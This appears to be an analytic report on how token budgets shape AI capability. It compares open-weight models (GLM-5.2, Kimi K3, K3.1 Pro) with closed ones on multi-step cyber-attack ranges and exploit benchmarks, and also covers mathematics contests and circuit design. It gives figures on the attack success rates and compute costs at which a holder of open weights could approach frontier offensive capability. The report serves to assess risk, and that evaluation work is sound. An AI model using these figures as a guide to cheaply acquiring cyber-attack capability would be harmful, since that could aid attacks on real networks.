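McFadyen and colleagues divided the progress between generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves at least twice, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it uses to solve them. The table gives the changes from the oldest to the newest model tested that their regressions imply for tasks of average difficulty.

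| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercises | +49 points | +22 points | 75% fewer |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | 49% fewer |
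| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |

Reach improved on every benchmark. On the capture-the-flag exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, it improved most on the harder tasks. The efficiency figures compare different sets of tasks, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens. On the 27 capture-the-flag exercises that every model could solve, the newest model used about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest.

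Greater efficiency helps holders with small budgets, who can now finish tasks that used to be too expensive. Greater reach mainly helps holders who can pay for long attempts, if the newly solvable tasks take many tokens. The slope of the curve after a model begins to succeed shows the net effect. That slope increased with newer models on the capture-the-flag exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but showed little or no trend on the other three benchmarks. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

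### Cybersecurity scores at larger budgets

AISI had first reported the effect in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, for which AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models on their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. This is a logarithmic curve, on which the gap between two holders depends only on the ratio of their budgets.

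Attempts at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. Nearly any organisation could pay that for one important task. AISI's expense came from running many tasks several times each.

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets, because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Beyond the lowest point, a rich holder may do better to spend extra money on new parallel attempts than on prolonging old ones.

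*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On a longer, 32-step attack scenario called The Last Ones, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, a further tenfold increase, improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. This required no special skill from the operator. At 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average, so it would have completed nearly 16 at 100 million if the largest gain was its own. Better weights mattered even more over the whole period, since GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed only 1.7 steps at 10 million tokens.

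The gains varied by task. On a second scenario, an attack on an industrial control system, the most recent models in the comparison completed fewer than two of seven steps on average. AISI also noted in March that METR's results suggested less benefit from very large budgets on some software tasks.

### How the time horizon changes with the budget

AISI's standard measure in cybersecurity is the time horizon at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the standard test allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep results comparable over time. In July, AISI recalculated the horizons at 50 million tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours, and the frontier horizon at the time rose from roughly two hours to 14.

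The relation between budget and horizon can be expressed as an elasticity, which METR describes as a ratio of logarithmic changes:

elasticity = log(new horizon / old horizon) / log(new budget / old budget).

With an elasticity of 1, a model given ten times the budget could complete tasks ten times as long. In AISI's first example, the horizon rose sixfold for a 20-fold budget, so the elasticity is 0.60. For the frontier, it rose sevenfold, so the elasticity is 0.65. If these elasticities held over a thousandfold range of budgets, the company's horizon would be 60 to 90 times as long as the research group's with the same model. However, a 20-fold range is weak support for that extrapolation.

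A study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, gives a higher figure. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of completing a 3.1-hour task with two million tokens, and a 10.5-hour task with 10 million. That is an elasticity of 0.76. But *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, describes the larger budget as a rerun of the tasks the model had failed, so those tasks got a second attempt as well as more tokens. On a task with a 50% chance of success, a second attempt with the same budget would raise the chance to 75%. The 10.5-hour horizon also lies outside the range of the data, since the longest tasks in the benchmarks listed in the summary take about 6.8 hours.

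AISI's estimate of 14 hours has the same weakness, since its longest task takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Nearly two-thirds of the human times are expert estimates rather than timed attempts. In May, AISI wrote that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded too often for horizons to be calculated. The July figures come from a curve fitted to data with few failures at the top of the range. The sixfold rise from 40 minutes to four hours is more reliable evidence because both figures fall within the range of task lengths.

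The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Among models released over the year before the July analysis, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the slope was measured on a logarithmic scale, the horizon at the larger budget triples in the time the one at the smaller budget doubles. The difference appears much smaller in AISI's two examples, where the horizon grew threefold at the smaller budget and 3.5-fold at the larger one between the first model and the current frontier. These figures aren't enough to determine how quickly the two horizons are diverging, because they are rounded and one pair is for a single model while the other is for the trend.

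### Human time and the tokens a task needs

Larger budgets extend the horizon partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI looked for the successful attempt by any model that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 capture-the-flag exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks. Even in these attempts, token use rose with the time a skilled person would need, so AISI infers that much of it comes from the work itself and not from wasteful models. A fixed budget then cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours (Folkerts and colleagues estimate 14), and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

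AISI describes the number of tokens a task needs as a power law in the time T a human takes to complete it. This number grows in proportion to T^β, with a fitted exponent β of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a human twice as long needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

AISI's examples imply a much steeper relation: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. From a minute to an hour, time rises 60-fold and tokens rise about a thousandfold, so β is log(1,000)/log(60), or 1.7. From an hour to a 40-hour working week, β is 1.9. "Thousands" and "billions" are imprecise, but β would still be about 1.5 if the one-minute task took almost 10,000 tokens and the one-week task took exactly one billion.

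The difference matters to holders because a budget R times as large covers tasks R^(1/β) times as long. If β is between 0.7 and 1, the company, with a thousand times the research group's budget, would cover tasks at least a thousand times as long. The examples imply a β of about 1.8 over the whole range from a minute to a week, and at that value the company would cover tasks only about 50 times as long.

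The Last Ones fits the lower exponent better. If a one-hour task takes one million tokens and this 20-hour task takes 30 million, β is about 1.1. The measured horizons fit the higher exponent, since an elasticity of 0.60 to 0.65 corresponds to a β of about 1.5 to 1.7. Both could be right, because the fitted exponent describes the single success that used the fewest tokens, whereas the horizon requires success four times out of five. Long tasks offer more opportunities to fail for reasons that extra tokens don't fix.

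The fitted exponent may also be too low. Errors in the estimates of human time tend to flatten a fitted line, and the data leave out long tasks that need more tokens than the evaluators allowed, since these never register as successes. AISI said in July that the full analysis was forthcoming, but it does not seem to have appeared yet. Until it does, it is safer to use the examples as a rough guide to the size of budgets than to calculate from them how much further a richer holder can reach.

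### Software projects that take billions of tokens

AISI cites one benchmark with far larger budgets than its own. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original program, read the documentation and test its own version any number of times. About a third of the tests used for scoring are hidden, so that a model can't pass by memorising the expected outputs. Each attempt on the regular leaderboard may use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days.

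Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines of code in 14 hours for $251, and its version failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes an unaided engineer would need two to 17 weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task. A holder limited to $10 could have paid for only 4% of the tokens this attempt used, while a small research group could have paid the full $251.

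Another attempt cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days. On work like this, time can become the limit before money does. A holder with a bigger budget then has to wait as long as anyone else running the same weights on equally fast hardware.

These results come from conditions that favour long attempts. The visible tests provide constant, reliable feedback, which few real projects have from the start. The programs are also open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no memory of and failed on others they partly remembered, but it can't rule out that memory helped.

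### From closed models to open weights

None of the models in AISI's sweeps has downloadable weights. Their customers get the same curves as a holder of open weights would, but a curve measured on Opus 4.6 is only indirect evidence about Kimi or GLM. It may still apply to them because open-weight models follow closed ones by several months. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. At that lag, the best open-weight models of December 2026 should be about as capable as the closed models of May or June, which are newer than any model in the June study.

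Similar scores at a small token budget don't guarantee similar gains at a large one. AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's cybersecurity tasks at a budget of only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, but Opus 4.6 was still improving at 50 million. If developers train open models mainly to do well on short tests, those models' scores could be the same at small budgets but level off much sooner as the budget grows.

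Some evidence also goes against the claim that newer models always gain more from compute. In the larger, less controlled collection of results in Ruiloba Portilla's analysis, the largest useful budget grew over time, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. Both findings can hold if successive models gain at the same rate but level off later. A holder with a large budget then still gets more out of each new release, while a holder whose budget ends before the old plateau sees no change in the gain per token.

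Suppose the pattern does carry over, and an open-weight model with AISI's first set of horizons is replaced by one with the second. A holder with 2.5 million tokens per task would go from 40-minute tasks to two-hour tasks, and a holder with 50 million would go from four-hour tasks to 14-hour tasks. The difference between them would grow from a little over three hours of human work to 12, and the ratio from six to seven. Better open weights would therefore raise both holders' capability but widen the gap between them, at least in cybersecurity and other work where a model can check its own progress. On work like HealthBench's medical conversations, a large budget gave almost no advantage, even with the newest models.

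## Open-weight and closed models compared at a common token limit

Evaluators can avoid extrapolating from closed models by testing an open-weight and a closed model on the same tasks with the same token limit. If the open-weight model does worse, it may lack something that more tokens can't supply, or it may need more tokens than the closed model to get the same result. In the second case, someone with the weights and enough money could make up the difference.

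The token multiplier is a convenient measure of how many times the closed model's token budget the open-weight model needs to reach the same score. If the multiplier is ten, only holders of the weights who can pay for ten times as many tokens can match the closed model on those tasks. If the open-weight model can't reach that score with any budget, no holder can match the closed model by spending more.

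### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, with earlier closed ones. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had released GLM-5.2 in June. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen of the tasks need only a general technical background, and eight usually need more than ten years of security experience.

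At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag behind closed models had been six to ten months.

AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with 100 million tokens per attempt. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from these two GLM-5.2 results. V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had never led in cybersecurity, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than seven months.

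The lag was therefore longer on the test with the larger budget, but that test also had much longer tasks. AISI reports in a footnote that when it raised the budget to 50 million tokens and ran its full set of 96 short tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. Opus 4.6 was still improving at 50 million tokens, so GLM-5.2 must have gained roughly as much from the extra budget. This makes it less likely that GLM-5.2 was trained to do well only on short tests, though matching models could miss a difference of a few points. The longer lag on The Last Ones is probably due to the length of the task.

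GLM-5.2's progress through The Last Ones fits this reading. It reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, and then stalled. If it were less token-efficient overall, it should have fallen behind earlier. AISI cautions that the curves can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2's equal scores on the short tasks suggest that it had trouble with long plans, unless the next step needed a skill that those tasks don't cover.

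### The American assessment and what counts as a token

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions the same month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model equal to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, a lag of four months, and to GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity is at the upper end of AISI's range.

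CAISI used much smaller budgets than AISI and counted tokens differently. For several tests it set a limit in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 500,000 different ones, and rereading brings its total input to 10 million. It has used 100,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 415,000 weighted tokens, well under a limit of one million. A limit of 2.5 million on all tokens read or written would have stopped it about a quarter of the way through. The same limit may therefore constrain two models quite differently if one works in many short turns and rereads its history more often.

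The size of the gap also varied widely between benchmarks. The table compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5, a closed model from April 2026.

| Benchmark | Budget per task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 500,000 weighted tokens | 75.3% | 81.0% | 5.7 points |
| ExploitBench (security flaws) | 300 messages | 21.4% | 40.7% | 19.3 points |
| CTF-Archive (capture-the-flag exercises) | 1 million weighted tokens | 39.3% | 70.5% | 31.2 points |
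| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 1 million weighted tokens | 41.7% | 78.0% | 36.3 points |

On three school mathematics contests, where both models scored above 95%, the gap was under three points. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding at similar token use, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't tune a model to it, which suggests the gap reflects a real difference in the weights. However, rebuilding a whole program can take many tokens, and a limit of one million may favour the model that needs fewer. Scores at that limit alone can't show how much of the 36-point gap would remain at 100 million tokens.

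Testers can also get less than a model's best performance without noticing. AISI made no special effort at elicitation for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. In CAISI's mathematics tests, scores were 5 to 10% lower without a short prompt, recommended by Z.ai, that only tells the model how to lay out its answer. A determined holder of the weights could spend weeks on such adjustments and would then see a smaller gap than the official testers did.

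### Kimi K3 and the price of catching up

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. With 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, a cyber range, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

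If the largest gain that Folkerts and colleagues measured was Opus 4.6's, that model would have reached about step 17. K3 would then be about five months behind on this range, similar to the lag for GLM-5.2. The score gap was so large because closed models had improved unusually fast in the spring.

K3's single success allows a rough estimate of how many more tokens it needs to match a leading closed model. If its true success rate is 10%, nine attempts give a 61% chance of at least one completion and twelve give 72%. Someone using 0.9 to 1.2 billion tokens on K3 would therefore do about as well as someone making one 100-million-token attempt with a leading closed model. This estimate of 9 to 12 times as many tokens depends heavily on the outcome of one K3 attempt. It also assumes that failed attempts have no consequence beyond the tokens used. The simulated network has no defenders and no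 penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real target might shut the intruder out after the first failure.

Catching up through longer attempts would probably take far more tokens. Opus 4.6 gained at most about six steps when its budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. If K3 kept gaining at that rate, it would need nearly a hundred times the token budget to close its 11.5-step gap with the leaders. A larger common limit wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap, because some closed models were also still improving on this range at 100 million tokens.

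An equal token limit may be unfair to Kimi models, which write a lot. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, K3's successor used 150 million tokens on a set of ten benchmarks, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. Suppose K3 also needs 1.7 times as many tokens for the same work. Its 100 million tokens would then do the work of about 58 million from a typical model. At six steps per tenfold increase in tokens, that difference would account for about 1.4 steps, a small part of the 11.5.

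The results on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, point more clearly to the weights as the cause of the gap. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never reached the benchmark's highest level of success, whereas UK AISI and CAISI found that the leading models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. K3's results therefore give no sign that more attempts would produce a success at that level.

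The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, as an explanation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so training examples collected from Claude would contain few good answers to them. K3 could then match Claude on ordinary benchmarks without learning advanced cyberattack skills. This is a guess about K3's training data. If it is right, K3 would need further training to gain those skills, and a larger token budget would help little.

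AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with these system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get the models with the safeguards on. K3 attempted all the tasks as released. On such tasks, someone running K3 may therefore get more help than a customer using a stronger closed model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), K3.1 Pro seems to use the same base model as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot AI used much more reinforcement learning and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. Any improvement over K3 at the same token budget would therefore come from the later training, not from a larger model.

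AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports in December that the model matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the budget as 200 million tokens per attempt, and the following results:

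| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts completed, step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10 completed, step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 completed | none completed, step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 completed | 0 of 12 completed |

Both models ran in the same scaffold. With so few attempts, AISI can't rule out modest differences between them. These results also show a tie at only one limit, 200 million tokens. Either model could be ahead at 10 million tokens or at two billion, so someone with a small budget can't learn much from the comparison about which one to prefer. Each successful K3.1 Pro attempt cost about $42, which suggests that most organisations could afford to run the models at the 200 million token limit.

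Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held since July. But the two estimates come from different ranges, and the December test allowed twice as many tokens per attempt. This time AISI also did not test exploit writing, where K3 was weakest and where Moonshot AI had cut back its successor.

By then the best closed models had moved well past Mythos 5. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the hardest range in every completed attempt, again with safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a fault in the test equipment ended its last attempt, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. AISI had not planted a route through Zero Energy.

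The difference between succeeding on every attempt and succeeding on none is far too large to be luck, and heavy spending doesn't seem to explain it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the compute for the quickest success at about $50, close to the cost of K3.1 Pro's successes on easier ranges. A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so the test somewhat exaggerates its lead. The lag for open-weight models at this level of ability is still unknown. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra in early September, and the lag will keep growing until an open-weight model solves the range.

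### Designing circuits under a time limit

In one comparison outside security, the open-weight model used more tokens and still scored lower. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 40 analog circuit layout tasks. The model receives a finished circuit diagram as text and has to arrange the transistors and wiring on a chip. It can check its layout with design software and revise it any number of times. Each model attempted every task three times, and scores ran from 0 to 1.

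| Model | Scaffold | Tokens per task | Score | Attempts that met every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Codex | 11.2 million | 0.75 | 70.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 12.2 million | 0.29 | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | InternBootcamp | 30.3 million | 0.46 | 27.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | OpenCode | 31.7 million | 0.26 | 14.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 34.5 million | 0.48 | 35.0% |

GLM-5.3 used about three times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra and scored 27 points lower on a 100-point scale. K3 used almost the same number as GPT-6 Astra and scored 46 points lower. A shortage of tokens can't explain either gap in any simple way.

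A shortage of time might explain some of the gap. Each attempt was limited to three hours, with no cap on tokens. GLM-5.3 Flash ran out of time in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. Checking and revising helped, since 90% of the layouts that eventually passed the manufacturing-rule check had not passed on the first try. GPT-6 Astra used the tools more on larger circuits, and its scores fell only a little as circuits grew. Several open-weight models used much of their time even on small circuits, and their scores dropped more steeply. Li and colleagues conclude that these models had too little time left for the extra work that larger circuits need.

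The speed of the servers also affects how much a model can do in three hours. Li and colleagues ran the open-weight models on their own cluster and reached the GPT models through OpenAI's service. Someone running GLM-5.3 Flash on faster hardware could get more revisions from it in the same time. Li and colleagues also have a competing product, a specialised system called Novara, which they rank first with a score of 0.82. They give no token count for it, so it can't be compared with the other models at a common token limit.

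### Spending across different systems

Like Ruiloba Portilla's grouped averages, the table above compares different systems, so it does not show how any one system's capability changes with token use. Reading it as a capability curve would imply a loss of 55 points per tenfold increase in tokens between GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3. High token use is also often a sign of failure, because a model can stop once it finishes a task, while one that is not making progress continues until it quits or runs out of time.

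*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), shows the same difficulty on a much larger scale. It draws on more than 250 industry experts and has over a thousand tasks from professional work, such as making a film effect or a 3D model from an architect's drawing. Each result is for a model paired with a scaffold. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 in Codex, solved under half of the easiest group of tasks and under 10% of the hardest, although it scored 82% on Terminal-Bench. The average across the main pairings was below 1% on the hardest group.

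When nearly every system scores close to zero, a chart of score against spending will be flat, even if some of those systems would improve a great deal with ten times the tokens. The scaffold alone could also explain a difference between two model-scaffold pairings. Sun and colleagues built the benchmark with the task, the agent and the computer it works on as separate, interchangeable parts, so an evaluator could easily run one pairing at several budgets.

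### Stalls that more tokens might cure

An attempt can stall for several reasons, and a bigger budget helps with only some of them. An average curve that flattens, as GLM-5.2's does after step 11, is consistent with most of these reasons, so evaluators would need to examine individual attempts and run further tests to tell which ones apply.

| What the attempts show | Likely cause | What would help |
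|---|---|---|
| Progress continues until the limit ends the attempt | The budget is too small | A longer attempt |
| Some attempts get past the difficult step, after very different numbers of tokens | The model has a low chance of finding the way through | A longer attempt or more attempts |
| The model gets past the step only when it starts there, with a short history | It loses track during long attempts | A better scaffold, or more frequent restarts |
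| The model never gets past the step, even from a fresh start with a far larger budget | It lacks the skill | Better weights |

GLM-5.3 Flash's timeouts on circuit layout may belong in the first row. AISI's short tasks suggest that GLM-5.2's result on The Last Ones belongs in the third, but a test that starts the model at step 12 would be much better evidence. It would also show whether the model could manage the later steps, which it can't attempt until it completes the earlier ones.

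A flat stretch in the average curve must be long to rule out later progress. Suppose that ten attempts each use 60 million tokens on the same step without getting past it, and that every token has the same small chance of producing the breakthrough. After those 600 million tokens, the breakthrough could still come as often as once per 200 million tokens, at the 95% confidence level. If the evaluator then raised each attempt's budget from 100 million to a billion tokens, anywhere from none to 99% of the attempts might get past the step. Only attempts that run well beyond the stall, preferably with ten times the tokens, can show whether it is permanent or temporary.

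K3 needs less investigation on The Last Ones because one of its ten attempts completed all 32 steps. The model can therefore do every step, and anyone who has the weights and can pay for more attempts should expect more successes.

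## Competition and record results in mathematics at small and large budgets

Some mathematics contests give every entrant the same hardware and time limit, while laboratories have set records using as much compute as they wanted. Comparing these results helps show how much of a record comes from the model's weights and how much from a compute budget that few holders of the weights have.

### Fifty problems on one processor

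The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize runs contests on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. Entrants run open-weight models on 50 hidden problems with numerical answers. NVIDIA's team won the second contest in 2025 with a score of 34. The company's *Math Test?* reports that the team had to wait five hours for the score of each run.

In the third contest, each run had five hours on a single H100, a high-end graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A forum thread started by Deleted User 968128 (2025), *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, reported a best score of 38 out of 50 in December 2025 and a prize of about $1.6 million for reaching 47. By April 2026 the top leaderboard score was 46, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026).

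Nitarach entered with gpt-oss-120b, which barely fits on the processor, and did no further training. The model made eight attempts at each problem, could run Python code, and chose its answer by a weighted vote. Over 21 runs it averaged 39.3, with scores from 34 to 42. *Beyond the Library* (2026) takes $3 as a standard price for an hour on a rented processor. At that price, a run costs $15, or 30 cents per problem.

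Nitarach also tried a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, with different numbers of attempts:

| Model | Attempts per problem | Share of attempts that were right | Average score out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 69% | 39.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 54% | 28.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 61% | 31.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 52% | 26 |

All the attempts share one processor, so running 32 at once leaves less time for each. The score of 26 comes from a single run, but it is lower than the scores of all three runs with eight attempts. On fixed hardware, running the larger model was a much better use of the five hours than running extra attempts with the smaller one.

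The contest's organisers found that gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts, and about 49 in 100 attempts. A hundred attempts of the length Nitarach used would cost under $4 per problem, so nearly anyone with the weights could generate a right answer to almost every problem, though picking it out is harder. Nitarach attributes the whole gap between the best vote, 42, and the organisers' 45.5 to poor selection, but some of it must come from the vote using only eight attempts instead of 20.

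More than 20 changes to the prompts and settings failed to improve the score reliably. Nitarach's explanation is that the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated, so varying the prompts could not make them more independent. The evidence for this is an artefact of the formula. If v of N attempts are right and p = v/N, the estimated correlation is

[v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)] = −1/(N − 1),

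whatever the value of v. All 19 estimates came out negative because they could not have come out any other way. The scores themselves still show that new prompts didn't help.

Nitarach reports that closed commercial models with enough compute solved all 50 of the second contest's problems in a March 2025 test by OpenAI and the organisers. These models were not bound by the contest's limits. They solved 16 more problems than the winning entry, but they had better weights as well as a larger budget, so the gap can't be attributed to compute alone.

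### The search behind DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model from November 2025, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest in which the best human scored 90. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained it both to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and to find faults in them. For the hardest problems they used a search with these steps:

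1. The model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. A check ends in a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The search keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its checks, preferring those that found a fault.
3. For each pair, the model writes a revised proof that tries to fix the fault. The new proofs join the pool.
4. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 of its checks, or after 16 rounds.

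If every revised proof also gets 64 checks, the number of model calls for one problem is:

| Stage | Proofs written | Checks | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial pool | 64 | 4,096 | 4,160 |
| One round of revision | 512 | 32,768 | 33,280 |
| Initial pool and 16 rounds | 8,256 | 528,384 | 536,640 |

Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, count only 64 revised proofs per round, which gives about 65,000 calls. Each call may use up to 128,000 tokens, so they put the limit at 8 billion tokens and a little over $3,000 per problem. With 512 revised proofs per round, the limit would be about $26,000.

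Actual costs were probably much lower, because most calls don't use their full allowance and easier problems stop early. If a call averages 16,000 tokens, at the price Dang and colleagues' figures imply, the initial pool costs about $25 and a full search about $3,200. DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems. The exam would cost around $3,500 if those 11 each stopped after the initial pool and the last one used every round, or $39,000 if every problem used every round. A small research group could perhaps pay for one such exam, but not routinely. Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun.

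Shao and colleagues give the Putnam score only for the full search, so it is unknown how much the search helped on that exam. Dang and colleagues list a score of 60.6% for the model on ProofBench, a set of 145 problems from the Putnam and from olympiads, apparently without the large search. That is well below its 98% on the Putnam, though the problems and graders differ. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), letting the model revise its proof up to seven times raised the average score substantially. But the model's own verifier graded those proofs, and it may miss the same errors as the prover.

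*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on the company's next model, also reports a high score at a large budget: a perfect 120 on the 2025 Putnam with what it calls substantial compute scaling. It gives results for a "practical" setting with eight limited attempts too, but on different problems, so the two results can't be used to plot capability against compute.

### A cheaper way to search

Dang and colleagues found that large searches use much of their compute to escape a failure in which a model revises a wrong proof until the checker accepts it. After that, neither the prover nor the checker finds anything left to fix. Running dozens of proofs in parallel makes it more likely that one avoids this failure.

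Their own method runs about four proof attempts at a time. When these stall, the model lists the unproved claims they depend on. Fresh copies of the model, which aren't shown the failed attempts, then try to prove each claim and its negation. If a copy proves the negation, the next round abandons the approach that relied on that claim.

On the 30 hardest problems of IMO-ProofBench, the method raised the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 15.2% with a single call to 66.7%, compared with 61.9% for DeepSeekMath-V2 with its full search. Dang and colleagues don't give the cost for V3.2. If it used about as many tokens as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the same method, roughly 2 million in each of two runs, each problem would cost a dollar or two. The method would then match DeepSeekMath-V2's search, which costs over a thousand times as much at its limit.

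That comparison makes the cheap method look somewhat better than it is. A language model graded its proofs, while human experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2's, and $3,000 is a limit, not an average. A cleaner test ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the claim-proving step on the same token budget. The model scored 55% with the step and 34.3% without it, so better software raised the score by about 20 points with no extra compute.

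### Gold at the 2026 olympiad

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight system entered in that year's IMO, where official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold-medal threshold. The system used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model. They wrote 384 proofs for each problem, and two of them checked every proof eight times each. If no proof passed all 16 checks, the system revised the best ones for up to eight rounds.

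For each problem, Moshkov and colleagues recorded how much compute the system had used by the time it had the proof it later submitted. The last column uses the $3 price from above, which is probably too low for the newer GB200 processors they used.

| Problem | Points out of 7 | Tokens | Processor-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.6 million | 12 | $35 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 million | 43 | $129 |
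| 5 | 7 | 36 million | 77 | $230 |
| 2 | 7 | 227 million | 479 | $1,438 |
| 3 | 1 | 106 million | 241 | $723 |
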